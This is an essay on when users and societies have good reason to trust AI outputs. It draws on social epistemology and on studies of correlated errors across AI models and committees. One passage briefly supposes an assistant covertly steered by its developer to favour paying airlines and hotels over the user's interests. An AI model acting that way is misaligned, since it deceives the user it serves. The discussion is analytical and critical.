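# When a society is justified in trusting AI outputs

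## What it means for a user, and for a society, to trust an AI system with good reason

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce diagnoses, legal summaries, forecasts, mathematical proofs and answers to everyday questions, and many people act on these without checking them. An AI output is any claim of this kind that someone may believe or act on. Whether to trust such outputs is partly an old question. Philosophers have long asked when a person may take somebody else's word, and social epistemology, the study of how people and institutions find out together what is true, offers several detailed answers. Most of them concern one listener and one speaker. AI outputs also raise the question for whole societies, and the answer for a society can differ from the answer for an individual.

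A user and a society can differ in whether they have good reason to trust the same AI system. For example, an engineer might have used a chatbot in her work for a year, running the code it wrote, redoing its load calculations by hand and listing its mistakes. She now knows that she can accept its unit conversions but must recheck its citations of building codes, so she has good reason to trust it for her own purposes. Her country then adopts the same chatbot in schools, courts and clinics. Her list doesn't show how well it summarises witness statements or how fairly it marks essays, and if nobody else in the country has checked, the country has no good reason to trust it for those uses. Conversely, a patient may believe a diagnosis only because the screen looked expensive, even though the health ministry has tested the diagnostic system for years on the country's own patients.

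### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on an output, whatever one thinks of the system. A clerk who has to use a translation program at work relies on it even if she thinks it is poor. Trust means taking the fact that a system produced an output as a reason to believe it, without checking it oneself. Irzik and Kurtulmus, in *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, illustrate the difference with the example of a dictator who fears poison. He drinks the water his aide offers only if the aide drinks from the same source. The dictator believes the water is safe because the aide believes it, but he learns what the aide believes by watching him drink, not by taking his word.

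Many philosophers think trust involves more than this. They define it as reliance on another's goodwill as well as competence, which is why people can feel betrayed when a friend fails them but not when an appliance does. Machines have no goodwill, so some of these philosophers call trust in them a category error. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2024) concede that AI systems lack motives and cannot truly betray anyone, but they still speak of trusting them. They argue that people can trust a system indirectly, through those who built or tested it, and that its opacity and autonomy leave users uncertain about what it will do, as people are when they trust each other. In *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, Isaac (2025) answers the objection by distinguishing moral trust, which expects honesty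 or benevolence, from epistemic trust, which expects only truth or expertise. He argues that only an epistemic kind of trust fits AI, and that it must also be collective and extend to the whole process that generates the outputs. Trust in the thin sense, where an output counts as a reason for belief, is epistemic and needs no theory of machine motives.

Trust is a person's attitude toward a source, while trustworthiness is a property of the source. For AI outputs, trustworthiness is mainly reliability, meaning how often outputs of a stated kind are right when people use them in a stated way. Trust is justified (many authors say "warranted") when the source is reliable for the purpose and the person has good reasons to trust it for that purpose.

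Writers differ over whether justified trust requires both good evidence and a trusted party that deserves it. Manzini and colleagues agree that what ultimately matters is whether the party deserves trust, but since users can only go by their evidence, they use a weaker sense in which trust is justified if the evidence makes it reasonable. Irzik and Kurtulmus require both, by analogy with knowledge, which requires a true belief as well as good grounds. Their main example is a 1998 study of twelve patients by the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield, which suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. An ordinary newspaper reader had decent reasons to believe him, since he worked at a major teaching hospital and had published in *The Lancet*, one of the most respected medical journals. But Wakefield had manipulated the data, so the reader's trust was justified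 only in the weaker sense, though the reader was not at fault. The stricter sense is more useful for a society, because an unreliable source does harm even when people have good reason to believe it.

### The single user

Manzini and colleagues hold that a user who trusts an AI assistant, a program that plans and carries out tasks requested in ordinary language, is also trusting its developer. Either can fail in competence or in alignment, meaning fit with the user's values and interests. An assistant deserves trust only if it can do what it is supposed to do and serves the user's interests. Its developer must therefore have the skill to build a capable assistant, and the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

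Alignment is harder to check than competence. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her taste, when the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. Every booking may still go through correctly. The engineer with her year of records is in a similar position. Her records cover only the system's competence, on her tasks and in the version she tested. If the developer took money to favour one supplier's components, she would not discover it by redoing the arithmetic, and an update could change the system's behaviour overnight. Developers know what a system optimises for and which safety checks it has undergone, and users mostly do not. Manzini and colleagues therefore ask for evidence at three levels: the design of the assistant, the practices of the company, and outside governance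 by bodies that can oversee both. They add that such evidence can signal trustworthiness but never prove it. Even a very careful user has to rely on others for this evidence, because no individual can produce it.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) looks more narrowly at one user facing one output. A lawyer may accept a correct answer because she examined the evidence for it or because it was fluently written. She has grounds for accepting it only in the first case, but an observer who counts only whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones would miss the difference. The paper proposes three conditions, all necessary: the system must make the limits of its competence visible, the user must be able to inspect and contest the basis of an output, and the system must treat users and affected communities as people whose knowledge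 counts.

These look too strong as conditions on justified trust in general. A long, honest record of right answers to questions of the same kind is a good reason to believe the next answer, even when the system shows no sources. The authors would reply that a source can be right on average and still give no warning when a particular question is beyond its competence. That reply is strong for high-stakes professional work, the setting they chose, where one bad answer can seriously harm a patient or a defendant, but it is much weaker for unit conversions.

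### Depending on people who know

Few users keep a year of records, and nobody could do so for most of what they believe. Hardwig (1985) starts from this fact in *Epistemic Dependence*. He lists beliefs that he holds without evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and argues that they can still be rational. A layperson can have good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to believe that an expert does. This holds even if the layperson has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge its merits and does not understand the result. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

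Hardwig sets two limits on deferring to experts. If one person vouches for another, who vouches for a third, the chain must end with someone who has the evidence. And a layperson may refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. The second limit applies directly to a company that vouches for a product it sells. The first is harder to meet with AI. A chain behind a doctor's diagnosis ends with someone who has examined the patient or the scan, but when an AI system gives a diagnosis, there may be nobody who has weighed the evidence for that particular claim. People can instead have evidence of how often the system's diagnoses of this kind, in patients like this one, turned out right. If nobody has that either, the chain doesn't end in evidence, however many officials and colleagues vouch for the system.

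In human inquiry, evidence is already spread very thinly across many people. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups then searched about 2.5 million photographs for the kind of event they wanted and found 47. Many of the authors could not have explained how the team arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig concludes that either people can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community as a whole knows it. He leaves the choice to the reader. This section returns to that choice below, because the case of the patient with the expensive screen raises it too.

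### Four conditions for warranted public trust

Irzik and Kurtulmus build their account of public trust on the single member of the public. She has warranted trust in scientists as the source of some claim only if:

1. the scientists believe the claim and communicate it to her honestly, directly or through others;
2. she takes the fact that they believe it and have said so as a strong reason to believe it, though one that other evidence could defeat;
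3. the claim is the output of reliable research that they carried out;
4. she relies on them because she has good reasons to think that the research was reliable and the communication honest.

Honesty and reliable production make the scientists trustworthy, while the other two conditions concern the person who trusts them. The paper also describes an "enhanced" trust, which further requires that the scientists weigh the risks of different errors as the public would.

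The idea of reliable production is straightforward to apply to AI. Irzik and Kurtulmus call research reliable if it follows methods that make the objective probability of a true result sufficiently high, and we can apply the same standard to a given model answering a given kind of question. But a scientific community endorses and monitors the methods they describe, while a single company may have trained and tested a commercial system privately. People can also take an AI's output as a reason for belief, perhaps too easily. Manzini and colleagues cite research finding that conversational systems tend to produce believable text even when it is nonsensical or untrue.

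The analogy is hard to maintain for honest communication, because that condition requires a source that believes what it says. Whether AI systems have beliefs is disputed, and so is whether their sentences count as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* reports that some philosophers deny that they do, because a speaker bears responsibility for testimony, while others would extend the theory of testimony to cover machines. There are two ways to adapt the condition. Karnatak and colleagues assess systems as if they had the relevant states, without assuming that they do, by checking, for example, whether the output signals uncertainty where the system is unreliable. The other way is to require honesty of the developer, who must report fully what the system can do and where it fails. A company that hides a bad test result betrays its customers in the ordinary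 sense, whatever we conclude about machine minds. It seems best to require both, because users can still be misled if a system seems candid but its developer conceals its record, or if the developer documents the system honestly but the system states guesses and well-founded answers in the same tone.

The condition about good reasons is the most expensive to meet. Irzik and Kurtulmus accept that laypeople can seldom judge the research itself. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they suggest that people judge the scientists, by their expertise, their honesty, their responsibility in inquiry (whether they share data and answer critics) and the existence of a consensus among trustworthy experts. Only some of this has a counterpart in AI:

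| Sign a layperson can use | For scientists | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Degrees, recognition by peers | No career to inspect; test results on the task in question come closest |
| Honesty | Absence of conflicts of interest, no past misconduct | The developer normally profits from trust, so its own word counts for less |
| Responsibility | Peer review, shared data, answers to critics | Whether the developer publishes its tests and responds to reported failures |
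| Consensus | Agreement among trustworthy experts, reports of national academies | Agreement among independent testers; several AI systems that agree may share the same mistake |

Somebody has to supply these signs. In the vaccine case, Britain's Medical Research Council reported twice, in 1998 and soon afterward, that the evidence did not support Wakefield, but it gave laypeople little by which to judge the scientists involved. Its 2001 report listed the reviewers' credentials, their possible conflicts of interest and the steps it had taken to manage them. The science had hardly changed, but the council had added reasons for trust that an outsider could use.

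The same evidence can be enough to justify trust for one part of the public but not for another, without either being irrational. In the Tuskegee experiments, doctors misled their African American subjects. Irzik and Kurtulmus hold that African Americans may therefore be justified in demanding more evidence of a researcher's honesty than people without that history.

### Three things "society trusts" can mean

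According to Irzik and Kurtulmus, the relevant public has warranted trust when "a sufficient number" of its members do. Who counts as the relevant public depends on context, but it is often all the adults in a country. Isaac cites a Capgemini report in which 73% of consumers worldwide said they trust AI-generated content, while 49% were unconcerned about its use to create fake news. Such a survey doesn't show how many people have good reasons for their trust.

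Society can also trust through its public bodies. Irzik and Kurtulmus mention in a footnote that a department of health may trust scientists on the public's behalf, and that this trust may not reduce to that of the individuals inside the department, but they don't pursue the case. It deserves more attention for AI, because a ministry or court administration often decides on a system before any citizen encounters it. A ministry can assemble test data that no household could, but its mistakes can affect everyone at once, and the people harmed had no part in the judgement.

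People may also trust the arrangements that govern AI, and leave individual systems to those arrangements. Knowles and Richards (2021) make the fullest case for this in *The Sanction of Authority*. Most researchers who study trust in AI, they observe, imagine a user who assesses a particular system, decides whether to accept the risk and then acts. Members of the public can do none of these things well, because they lack the expertise, they often do not notice that AI is involved, and nobody asks for their consent. They are mostly subject to AI rather than users of it, so they have no purchase to withhold, and their distrust does not discipline companies through the market. And as AI systems multiply, judging them one by one becomes impractical.

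On this view, the public can trust "AI-as-an-institution", by which the authors mean the wider system of rules for AI and the means of enforcing them, not the companies. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they look for three things in a working institution: shared signs by which people can recognise trustworthy AI, norms backed by visible sanctions, and officials with the power to examine systems and enforce decisions. Developers would write documentation for expert auditors, since consumers could hardly interpret it. The authors even think that explaining a model's inner workings to the public could do harm by implying that each citizen should judge it. People need to know only that someone competent has the resources to examine AI and the authority to act on the findings.

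This relieves the citizen of an impossible task, and it describes fairly well how people treat drinking water or lifts. But Knowles and Richards are explaining how public trust would grow, and on their account it grows when people see the institution upholding its own rules. A well-publicised certificate backed by a weak audit might produce the same confidence for years. They do ask for genuine auditing, with checks on those who hold power, but they don't state sharply enough that the arrangements must work and that the public must have some reason to think so other than the institution's show of compliance. Otherwise the trust has the same defect as the newspaper reader's trust in Wakefield.

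### When a group has good grounds

These three meanings raise the more general question of when a group is justified in believing something, such as a ministry believing that a diagnostic system is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main answers. Frederick Schmitt held that every member of the group must have a justified belief in the same thing. Critics find this too demanding, and a country could not realistically meet it. A weaker version requires justified belief from only a large enough share of the members, which is close to what Irzik and Kurtulmus say of the public.

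Alvin Goldman's general theory, process reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if a reliable way of forming beliefs produced it. A group forms its beliefs by a procedure, such as majority voting, that turns its members' beliefs into a group belief. The group's belief is justified if the procedure tends to produce truths when the members' beliefs are justified. Whether many votes improve on one depends on how independent the voters' mistakes are.

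Jennifer Lackey objects that such a procedure can leave important evidence unused. *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence* (2023) summarises the two conditions of her own account before questioning them. First, a significant proportion of the group's operative members, roughly those whose views settle what the group does, must justifiably believe the claim, on grounds that remain consistent when combined. Second, the total evidence that members have, or should have had, must sufficiently support the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia states this second condition as a thought experiment in which all members disclose the relevant evidence and the group deliberates on it rationally. The claim should still be sufficiently probable afterwards.

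A hypothetical hospital shows how Goldman's and Lackey's accounts differ. Ten departments each try out an AI system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. Nine find that it works well and vote to keep it. The tenth, which treats mostly very old patients, has records of several missed infections that no other department has seen. Each of the nine favourable judgements is justified on that department's own evidence, and a majority vote turns them into the hospital's belief that the system is safe for its patients. That belief is justified on a simple reading of Goldman, but not on Lackey's account if the tenth department's records, once shared, would outweigh the evidence that the system is safe.

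Lackey's account suits AI well, because failures tend to turn up in scattered places and because developers hold test results that the public has not seen. Its phrase "should have had" means that a regulator that never asked for those results cannot plead ignorance of them. One difficulty is that the 2023 paper doubts Lackey's verdict on the cases that led her to the account, in which most of a group of museum guards justifiably believe the same thing on different grounds. Jessica Brown's later account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is based like Goldman's on what members report, but does not require the reported beliefs to be justified, and she argues that this avoids Lackey's objections. Another difficulty is that philosophers built these theories for juries, panels, teams and governments, which can reach a view and hold it, while a whole society may have no single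 belief to assess. A society can still have collective justification in a looser sense, with adequate grounds spread over its members and institutions. Lackey's test is useful there as a warning that grounds are not adequate if they would fail once people pooled their evidence.

### Whether people must be able to say why

If an AI system's outputs are reliable and auditors, regulators and courts do their work, is a society justified in trusting those outputs even if hardly anyone could explain why?

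Contessa (2021), in *It Takes a Village to Trust Science*, argues that it is mainly societies that trust or distrust science, and that individuals largely follow the society or social group they belong to. He criticises accounts that start from individual citizens because they either idealise science or overburden citizens, who have limited time and ability to find out which experts to believe. He would therefore remedy bad distrust by improving a society's "socio-epistemic infrastructure", the social machinery through which knowledge reaches people, rather than by persuading citizens one at a time. Knowles and Richards think people should be able to live unharmed by AI without knowing anything technical about it. And if Hardwig is right that a community can know what no member knows, then the society of the patient who believed the expensive-looking screen has grounds for his diagnosis,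 even if he could not give them himself.

Irzik and Kurtulmus would not accept this for the patient, because if he has no good reasons, he is right to trust the system largely by luck. His lack of reasons also matters in practice. He would have believed a worse system just as readily if it had the same screen, so his trust will not fall if the system deteriorates. A society made up entirely of such patients would trust the system just as much however far its quality declined, and officials would feel no pressure to keep testing it.

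The reasons required may be modest, though. Someone who can say that the health ministry tests these systems on patients like him, and withdraws the ones that fail, has a good reason to think that others have good reasons, which is what Hardwig asks for. He need not know how the system works. Irzik and Kurtulmus believe that parents could reach this position in the vaccine controversy "with some effort", since the council's 2001 report was on a public website by the time the story peaked in 2002. Contessa's complaint is about this effort. About half of that year's press stories gave Wakefield's claims and the scientific consensus equal space, and 32% contained only information against the vaccine, so a parent who took a normal interest in the news would have been misled.

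Both sides are partly right. Good reasons that only a determined reader can find will not justify many people's trust, and an institution that no outsider can judge may stop working without anyone's trust changing. A defensible middle position is that not everyone must be able to explain why a system deserves trust, but enough people must, in enough different places, for bad news about it to reach those who trust it. How many are enough is unsettled. Irzik and Kurtulmus's definition refers to a "sufficient number" without giving a figure. Counting people would not be enough to set one, because a thousand people who all learned from the same press release share a single reason.

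## Why individual good reasons may not add up to a collective one

If a thousand people each sensibly believe the same press release and it is wrong, they will all be wrong, and asking more of them will not reveal the mistake. Philosophers and economists have studied for decades how people can be reasonable individually but not collectively, mostly without AI in mind. Much of their work applies directly to a society in which many people consult the same few AI systems.

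### The independence thesis

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks examine the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. If so, good advice for a lone inquirer may be bad advice for a community, and vice versa. They find that whether the claim is true depends on what "rational" means.

Their model is a network of scientists who all face the same problem. At each step every scientist chooses one of a fixed set of actions, such as testing one of several theories or giving a patient one of several treatments. The results depend partly on chance, and each scientist sees her own and those of her direct neighbours. A method is a rule that turns everything she has seen so far into probabilities for her next choice. Nobody can guarantee the exact truth from limited data, so the authors ask only whether a method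 succeeds in the long run, meaning that the probability of choosing a best action approaches one. They define four versions of this standard:

- A method is *convergent in isolation* if a scientist who works alone with it succeeds.
- A set of methods is *convergent in an isolated group* if everyone succeeds whenever the network's members use all the methods in the set and no others.
- A method is *universally convergent* if its user succeeds in any network, even among neighbours who never learn.
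- A set of methods is *group universally convergent* if its users succeed within any larger network, provided they use every method in the set and chains of fellow users connect them.

A method that leads a lone researcher to the best theory can fail when a group uses it. Suppose a psychologist usually tests the theory that has done best so far but sometimes picks one at random, less often as evidence accumulates. If she works alone, the probability of a random pick at step n is 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she never stops exploring and eventually finds the best theory. If she also hears from two colleagues, she has three times the evidence, and her rule lowers the probability to 1/n³. These probabilities add up to only about 1.2, so she can expect barely more than one random pick in her whole career. Her colleagues follow the same rule, so all three can settle on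 an inferior theory after a little bad luck.

Conversely, a group can succeed with methods that can fail for an individual. Suppose each psychologist has a favourite theory, which she tests with probability 1/n, and otherwise tests whatever has done best. Alone, she can get stuck, because she never tries anything else. But if every theory has at least one such supporter, the best theory keeps being tested and the results spread through the network. Under the universal standard, a group whose members all use universally convergent methods always succeeds, though a group can also succeed without any such members.

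Hospitals could repeat the psychologists' mistake with a diagnostic system. Each hospital might sensibly run fewer comparisons between the system and the alternatives because others have already published so many, until hardly any hospital runs them. The theorems apply to endless inquiry in a network that never changes, so they prove that what is rational for each member can differ from what is rational for the group, but not that this happens often.

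### One juror improves and the jury gets worse

*Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability* (Daoust 2022) gives an example in which three jurors hear the same evidence in five cases, do not confer, and decide by majority. Every defendant is guilty. William and Harry reason in ordinary ways, and each is right in three of the five cases (60%). Melania's methods are odd, and she is right in only two (40%). When she learns this, she adopts better methods and also reaches 60%.

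| Case | William | Harry | Melania before | Jury before | Melania after | Jury after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |

The jury's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. Melania now votes correctly in cases 1 and 3, but this doesn't change the verdicts because William and Harry agree in both. She now votes incorrectly in case 5, where William and Harry disagree and her vote decides the verdict.

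Daoust warns that such tables can mislead, so he also works with probabilities. Suppose 65% of cases are ordinary and the rest belong to a special type. Regular jurors are right in 99% of ordinary cases and 50% of special ones, while erratic jurors are right in 10% and 90%. Overall, a regular juror is right about 82% of the time and an erratic one 38%. Yet a jury of five regular jurors is right only 82.5% of the time, while a jury of three regular and two erratic jurors is right about 91% of the time. The regular jurors almost always outvote the erratic ones in ordinary cases, and in special cases, where the regular jurors are only guessing, the erratic jurors' votes help. Daoust thinks that a foundation whose readers vote on grant proposals could be in this position. The effect requires erratic jurors who are strong where the others are weak, and if a juror were bad at both types of case,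 the jury would do better if that juror became more reliable.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

A shared adviser can have the same effect on a group with no erratic members. Suppose eleven people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least six are right is about 92%, which is the sum of C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k) for k from 6 to 11.

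Now all eleven adopt an AI system that is right 85% of the time and repeat its answer. Each person's accuracy rises by 15 percentage points. But the group has one opinion repeated eleven times, so the majority is also right 85% of the time, and its error rate nearly doubles, from 8% to 15%.

Suppose they switch one at a time and the AI's mistakes are independent of the people's. With one or two adopters, the majority is right about 94% of the time, more often than before, because the group has gained an accurate vote whose mistakes differ from everyone else's. The third adopter brings the figure back to 92%, the fourth to 90% and the fifth to 87%. From the sixth adopter on, the AI decides every vote and the figure stays at 85%. Every adopter becomes more accurate by switching, but each switch from the third to the sixth makes the group less accurate.

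If all eleven people know the system's record, each of them is justified in trusting it. But as a group, they have replaced eleven separate grounds for belief with one. An AI that was right 95% of the time would still have been more accurate than the majority of the eleven, but an AI must be more accurate to improve on a larger group. The majority of 101 independent people, each right 70% of the time, is right more than 99.99% of the time.

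### What a hundred opinions are worth

Real assessors usually fall somewhere between full independence and mere repetition. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when assessors always err together. If every pair among n assessors has the same correlation, the effective number of independent assessments is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

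*Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies combinations of AI models that handle images and text, credits the formula to Kish (1965). The formula follows from the variance of an average. If one assessment has variance σ², the average of n independent ones has variance σ²/n, and correlation ρ between the assessments multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing n by that multiplier gives the number of independent assessments whose average would have the same variance.

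A hundred assessments with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 100/50.5, or about two, independent ones. Ten thousand would also count as about two, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. In an example from competition mathematics in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts by one AI model at a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6.

### Whether different systems make different mistakes

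Using several AI systems instead of one helps only to the extent that they fail on different questions, or at least in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this for large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the team looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design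 agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the team accounted for company and design.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They calculate how much more often two models agree than independent models with the same accuracy would, as a share of the largest possible excess. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity also affects checking, because developers increasingly use one model to grade another. All nine models that the team used as graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for accuracy.

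The models in both studies are old by now, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included recent ones. Their models judged which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers:

| Group of AI judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
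| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three leading models from three companies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same one, so rival institutions that build their own AI may still make the same mistakes. The table also shows that the effective number of judges is not enough to predict accuracy, since the three leading models had the most accurate majority vote despite their high correlation, because each was so accurate. They lost this advantage on 300 pairs from another dataset, which concerned the safety of responses, where their majority was right 68% of the time, compared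 with 71% for the majority of all eleven judges.

Adding more models also reduces errors only up to a limit. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. They estimate a latent correlation, which is the correlation between the underlying scores that they assume produce each yes-or-no vote, so their figures can't be used directly in the effective-number formula. The correlation was about 0.6 between open models of different families. The median was 1.00 between repeated answers from a single model, so asking the same chatbot again adds almost nothing. They also prove that if members are each right with probability p, where p is above one half, and share a latent correlation ρ, then the error rate of an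 infinitely large majority is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the error rate is about 14%, compared with 20% for one member alone, so an unlimited committee removes less than a third of the errors.

In two benchmark studies, groups of AI models did worse than the best single model or barely better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-member juries drawn from its five best AI judges, and the best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

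Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option attracts people as well as machines, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked as an error. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation they measured barely changed. But they report this for their main group of weaker judges, which err on more than a third of pairs. Among judges that err on only 8% of pairs, a few bad labels could account for much of the agreement. Human experts also share misconceptions, and none of these studies measures human and AI correlations on the same factual questions. On creative tasks, Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, did compare the two and found that different models' responses resemble each other much more than different people's do.

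### What AI advice does to groups of people

People rarely repeat an AI's answer word for word, so a group that takes its advice may keep some of its diversity. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), on the decision aids that people choose, states that such a group improves only if its diversity falls more slowly than its average individual error. Suppose the right answer is 100, and two people estimate 80 and 120. Each is off by 20, but their average is exactly right. After consulting the same adviser, they say 108 and 112. Both are now closer to the truth, but their average is off by 10.

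Most evidence that AI narrows what groups produce comes from studies of writing. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that AI help can improve individual texts while reducing the variety among writers. In a preregistered experiment, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that a group's metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. Groups still benefited from having diverse writers only when people generated the ideas themselves. But *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) detected no convergence between participants who wrote advice about a dilemma after talking to a language model. Their texts borrowed words from their own conversations, but perhaps did not converge because those conversations had developed differently.

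Other experiments measured accuracy rather than variety. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people predicted incomes, reoffending and dating outcomes with advice from several AIs. Advice from three AIs made individuals more accurate in most cases, whether or not the AIs agreed, but advice from five that split almost evenly brought no gain. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) tested AI fact-checks of health claims. The majority of participants was right about three of five statements before seeing deliberately wrong feedback on them, and the paper reports that plausible AI feedback could override the majority's correct judgment. But bad advice also makes individuals less accurate. None of these experiments shows the full pattern in the example of the eleven people, where advice makes each person more accurate and the majority less so. The case for that pattern rests on the arithmetic and on the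 measured correlations between systems.

### Copying earlier adopters

Institutions often decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones did. Suppose hospitals decide in turn whether to buy a diagnostic system that is as likely to be bad as good. Each hospital runs its own trial, which is right 70% of the time. It also knows what earlier hospitals decided, but not what their trials found.

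The first hospital follows its own trial, and so does the second, even if the two trials disagree. If both buy the system, the third should buy it whatever its own trial shows, because two favourable trials outweigh one unfavourable one. The fourth can work out that the third would have bought it anyway, so it learns nothing from that purchase and faces the same choice as the third. The same is true of every later hospital, so even a thousand purchases would be based on only two trials. Economists call this an information cascade.

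A bad system passes two trials in a row with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and fails two in a row with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If the two trials disagree, the next hospital starts afresh. So in the long run, hospitals will adopt a bad system in 9/(9 + 49) of cases, or about 16%, however many hospitals there are. If just eleven hospitals pooled their trials and followed the majority, they would be wrong 8% of the time.

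Each hospital in the queue acted sensibly, but a patient who hears that a thousand hospitals use the system may have fewer than a thousand independent reasons to trust it. Hospitals would fix much of this problem by publishing their trial results as well as their decisions to buy. That would not be enough on its own, since the psychologists in the network shared all their results and still got stuck when they stopped exploring.

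### Leaving the checks to others

Somebody must also be willing to run the trials. Whoever runs one pays for it, while everyone who uses the system benefits from the finding. Economists call such findings public goods, and people tend to leave public goods to others. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues mention the free-rider problem as a familiar case of rational agents bringing about an outcome they would all prefer to avoid. Suppose a proper trial of a triage system costs a clinic €2,000 and would save each of 1,000 clinics €500 in avoided mistakes. The trial is worth €500,000 to the clinics together, but no single clinic has a financial reason to pay for it.

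Having more users can make it less likely that anyone checks an output, even if checking is worth the effort to each of them. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose there are n users and one check is enough for everybody. The check is worth b to each user and takes effort c from whoever does it, with c smaller than b. If users cannot coordinate and all behave alike, each will check with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between checking and waiting. The probability that nobody checks is then (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the effort is a fifth of the benefit, nobody checks 4% of the time with two users and about 20% of the time with a hundred.

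People often trust a popular AI system because they think somebody would surely have noticed if it were unreliable. That is a good reason if some people have been checking, but not if everyone has relied on it instead of checking.

### Losing the ability to check

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that relying on AI outputs can also erode the ability to check them. Hila distinguishes two ways of being justified in a belief: getting it from a source that is usually right, and understanding why it is true, which is called reflective justification. A community needs both, because people can safely take beliefs from others only if they keep assessing their sources and if experts understand their own fields.

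Hila argues that language models reliably pass on information whose grounds other people established, but lack reflective justification for it. The more reliable the models become, the less reason a professional has to understand the subject. One lawyer or engineer may sensibly save effort by relying on them, but when a whole profession does so, fewer people can produce new knowledge or recognise a failure. Hila proposes norms for individual use, rules within institutions and, where necessary, legal constraints.

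Hila also holds that only reflective justification produces knowledge, which reliabilists such as Goldman would reject. The practical worry does not depend on that claim, because measuring how often a system is right requires comparing its outputs with the ground truth, meaning answers established independently of the system, and in many fields only trained people can establish those answers. But the argument is conceptual, so it cannot show how quickly skills decline or how many experts a society needs to keep.

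### Replacing one's own evidence or adding to it

Whether users keep exercising their own judgement depends partly on what they should do with it once a system is better than they are. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) starts from a view he calls AI preemptionism, which extends the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account of human authorities. On this view, users should replace their own reasons with the output of a recognised, reliable system. The argument is that if the system has a better track record than the user, combining their views will only make the user less accurate.

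Lange rejects this for three reasons. The system may have missed something the user knows, but its success will lead her to assume that it took everything into account. AI can also shape what people see and believe, and because its outputs show no hesitation or self-doubt, they have few signs that anything is wrong. And a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis no longer has any grounds she understands. Lange would have her treat the output as a weighty reason alongside her own. She defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders if:

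1. the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
2. there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
3. a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
4. she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He argues that this keeps experts in practice and gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values. He thinks few current systems meet the requirements for such deference, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

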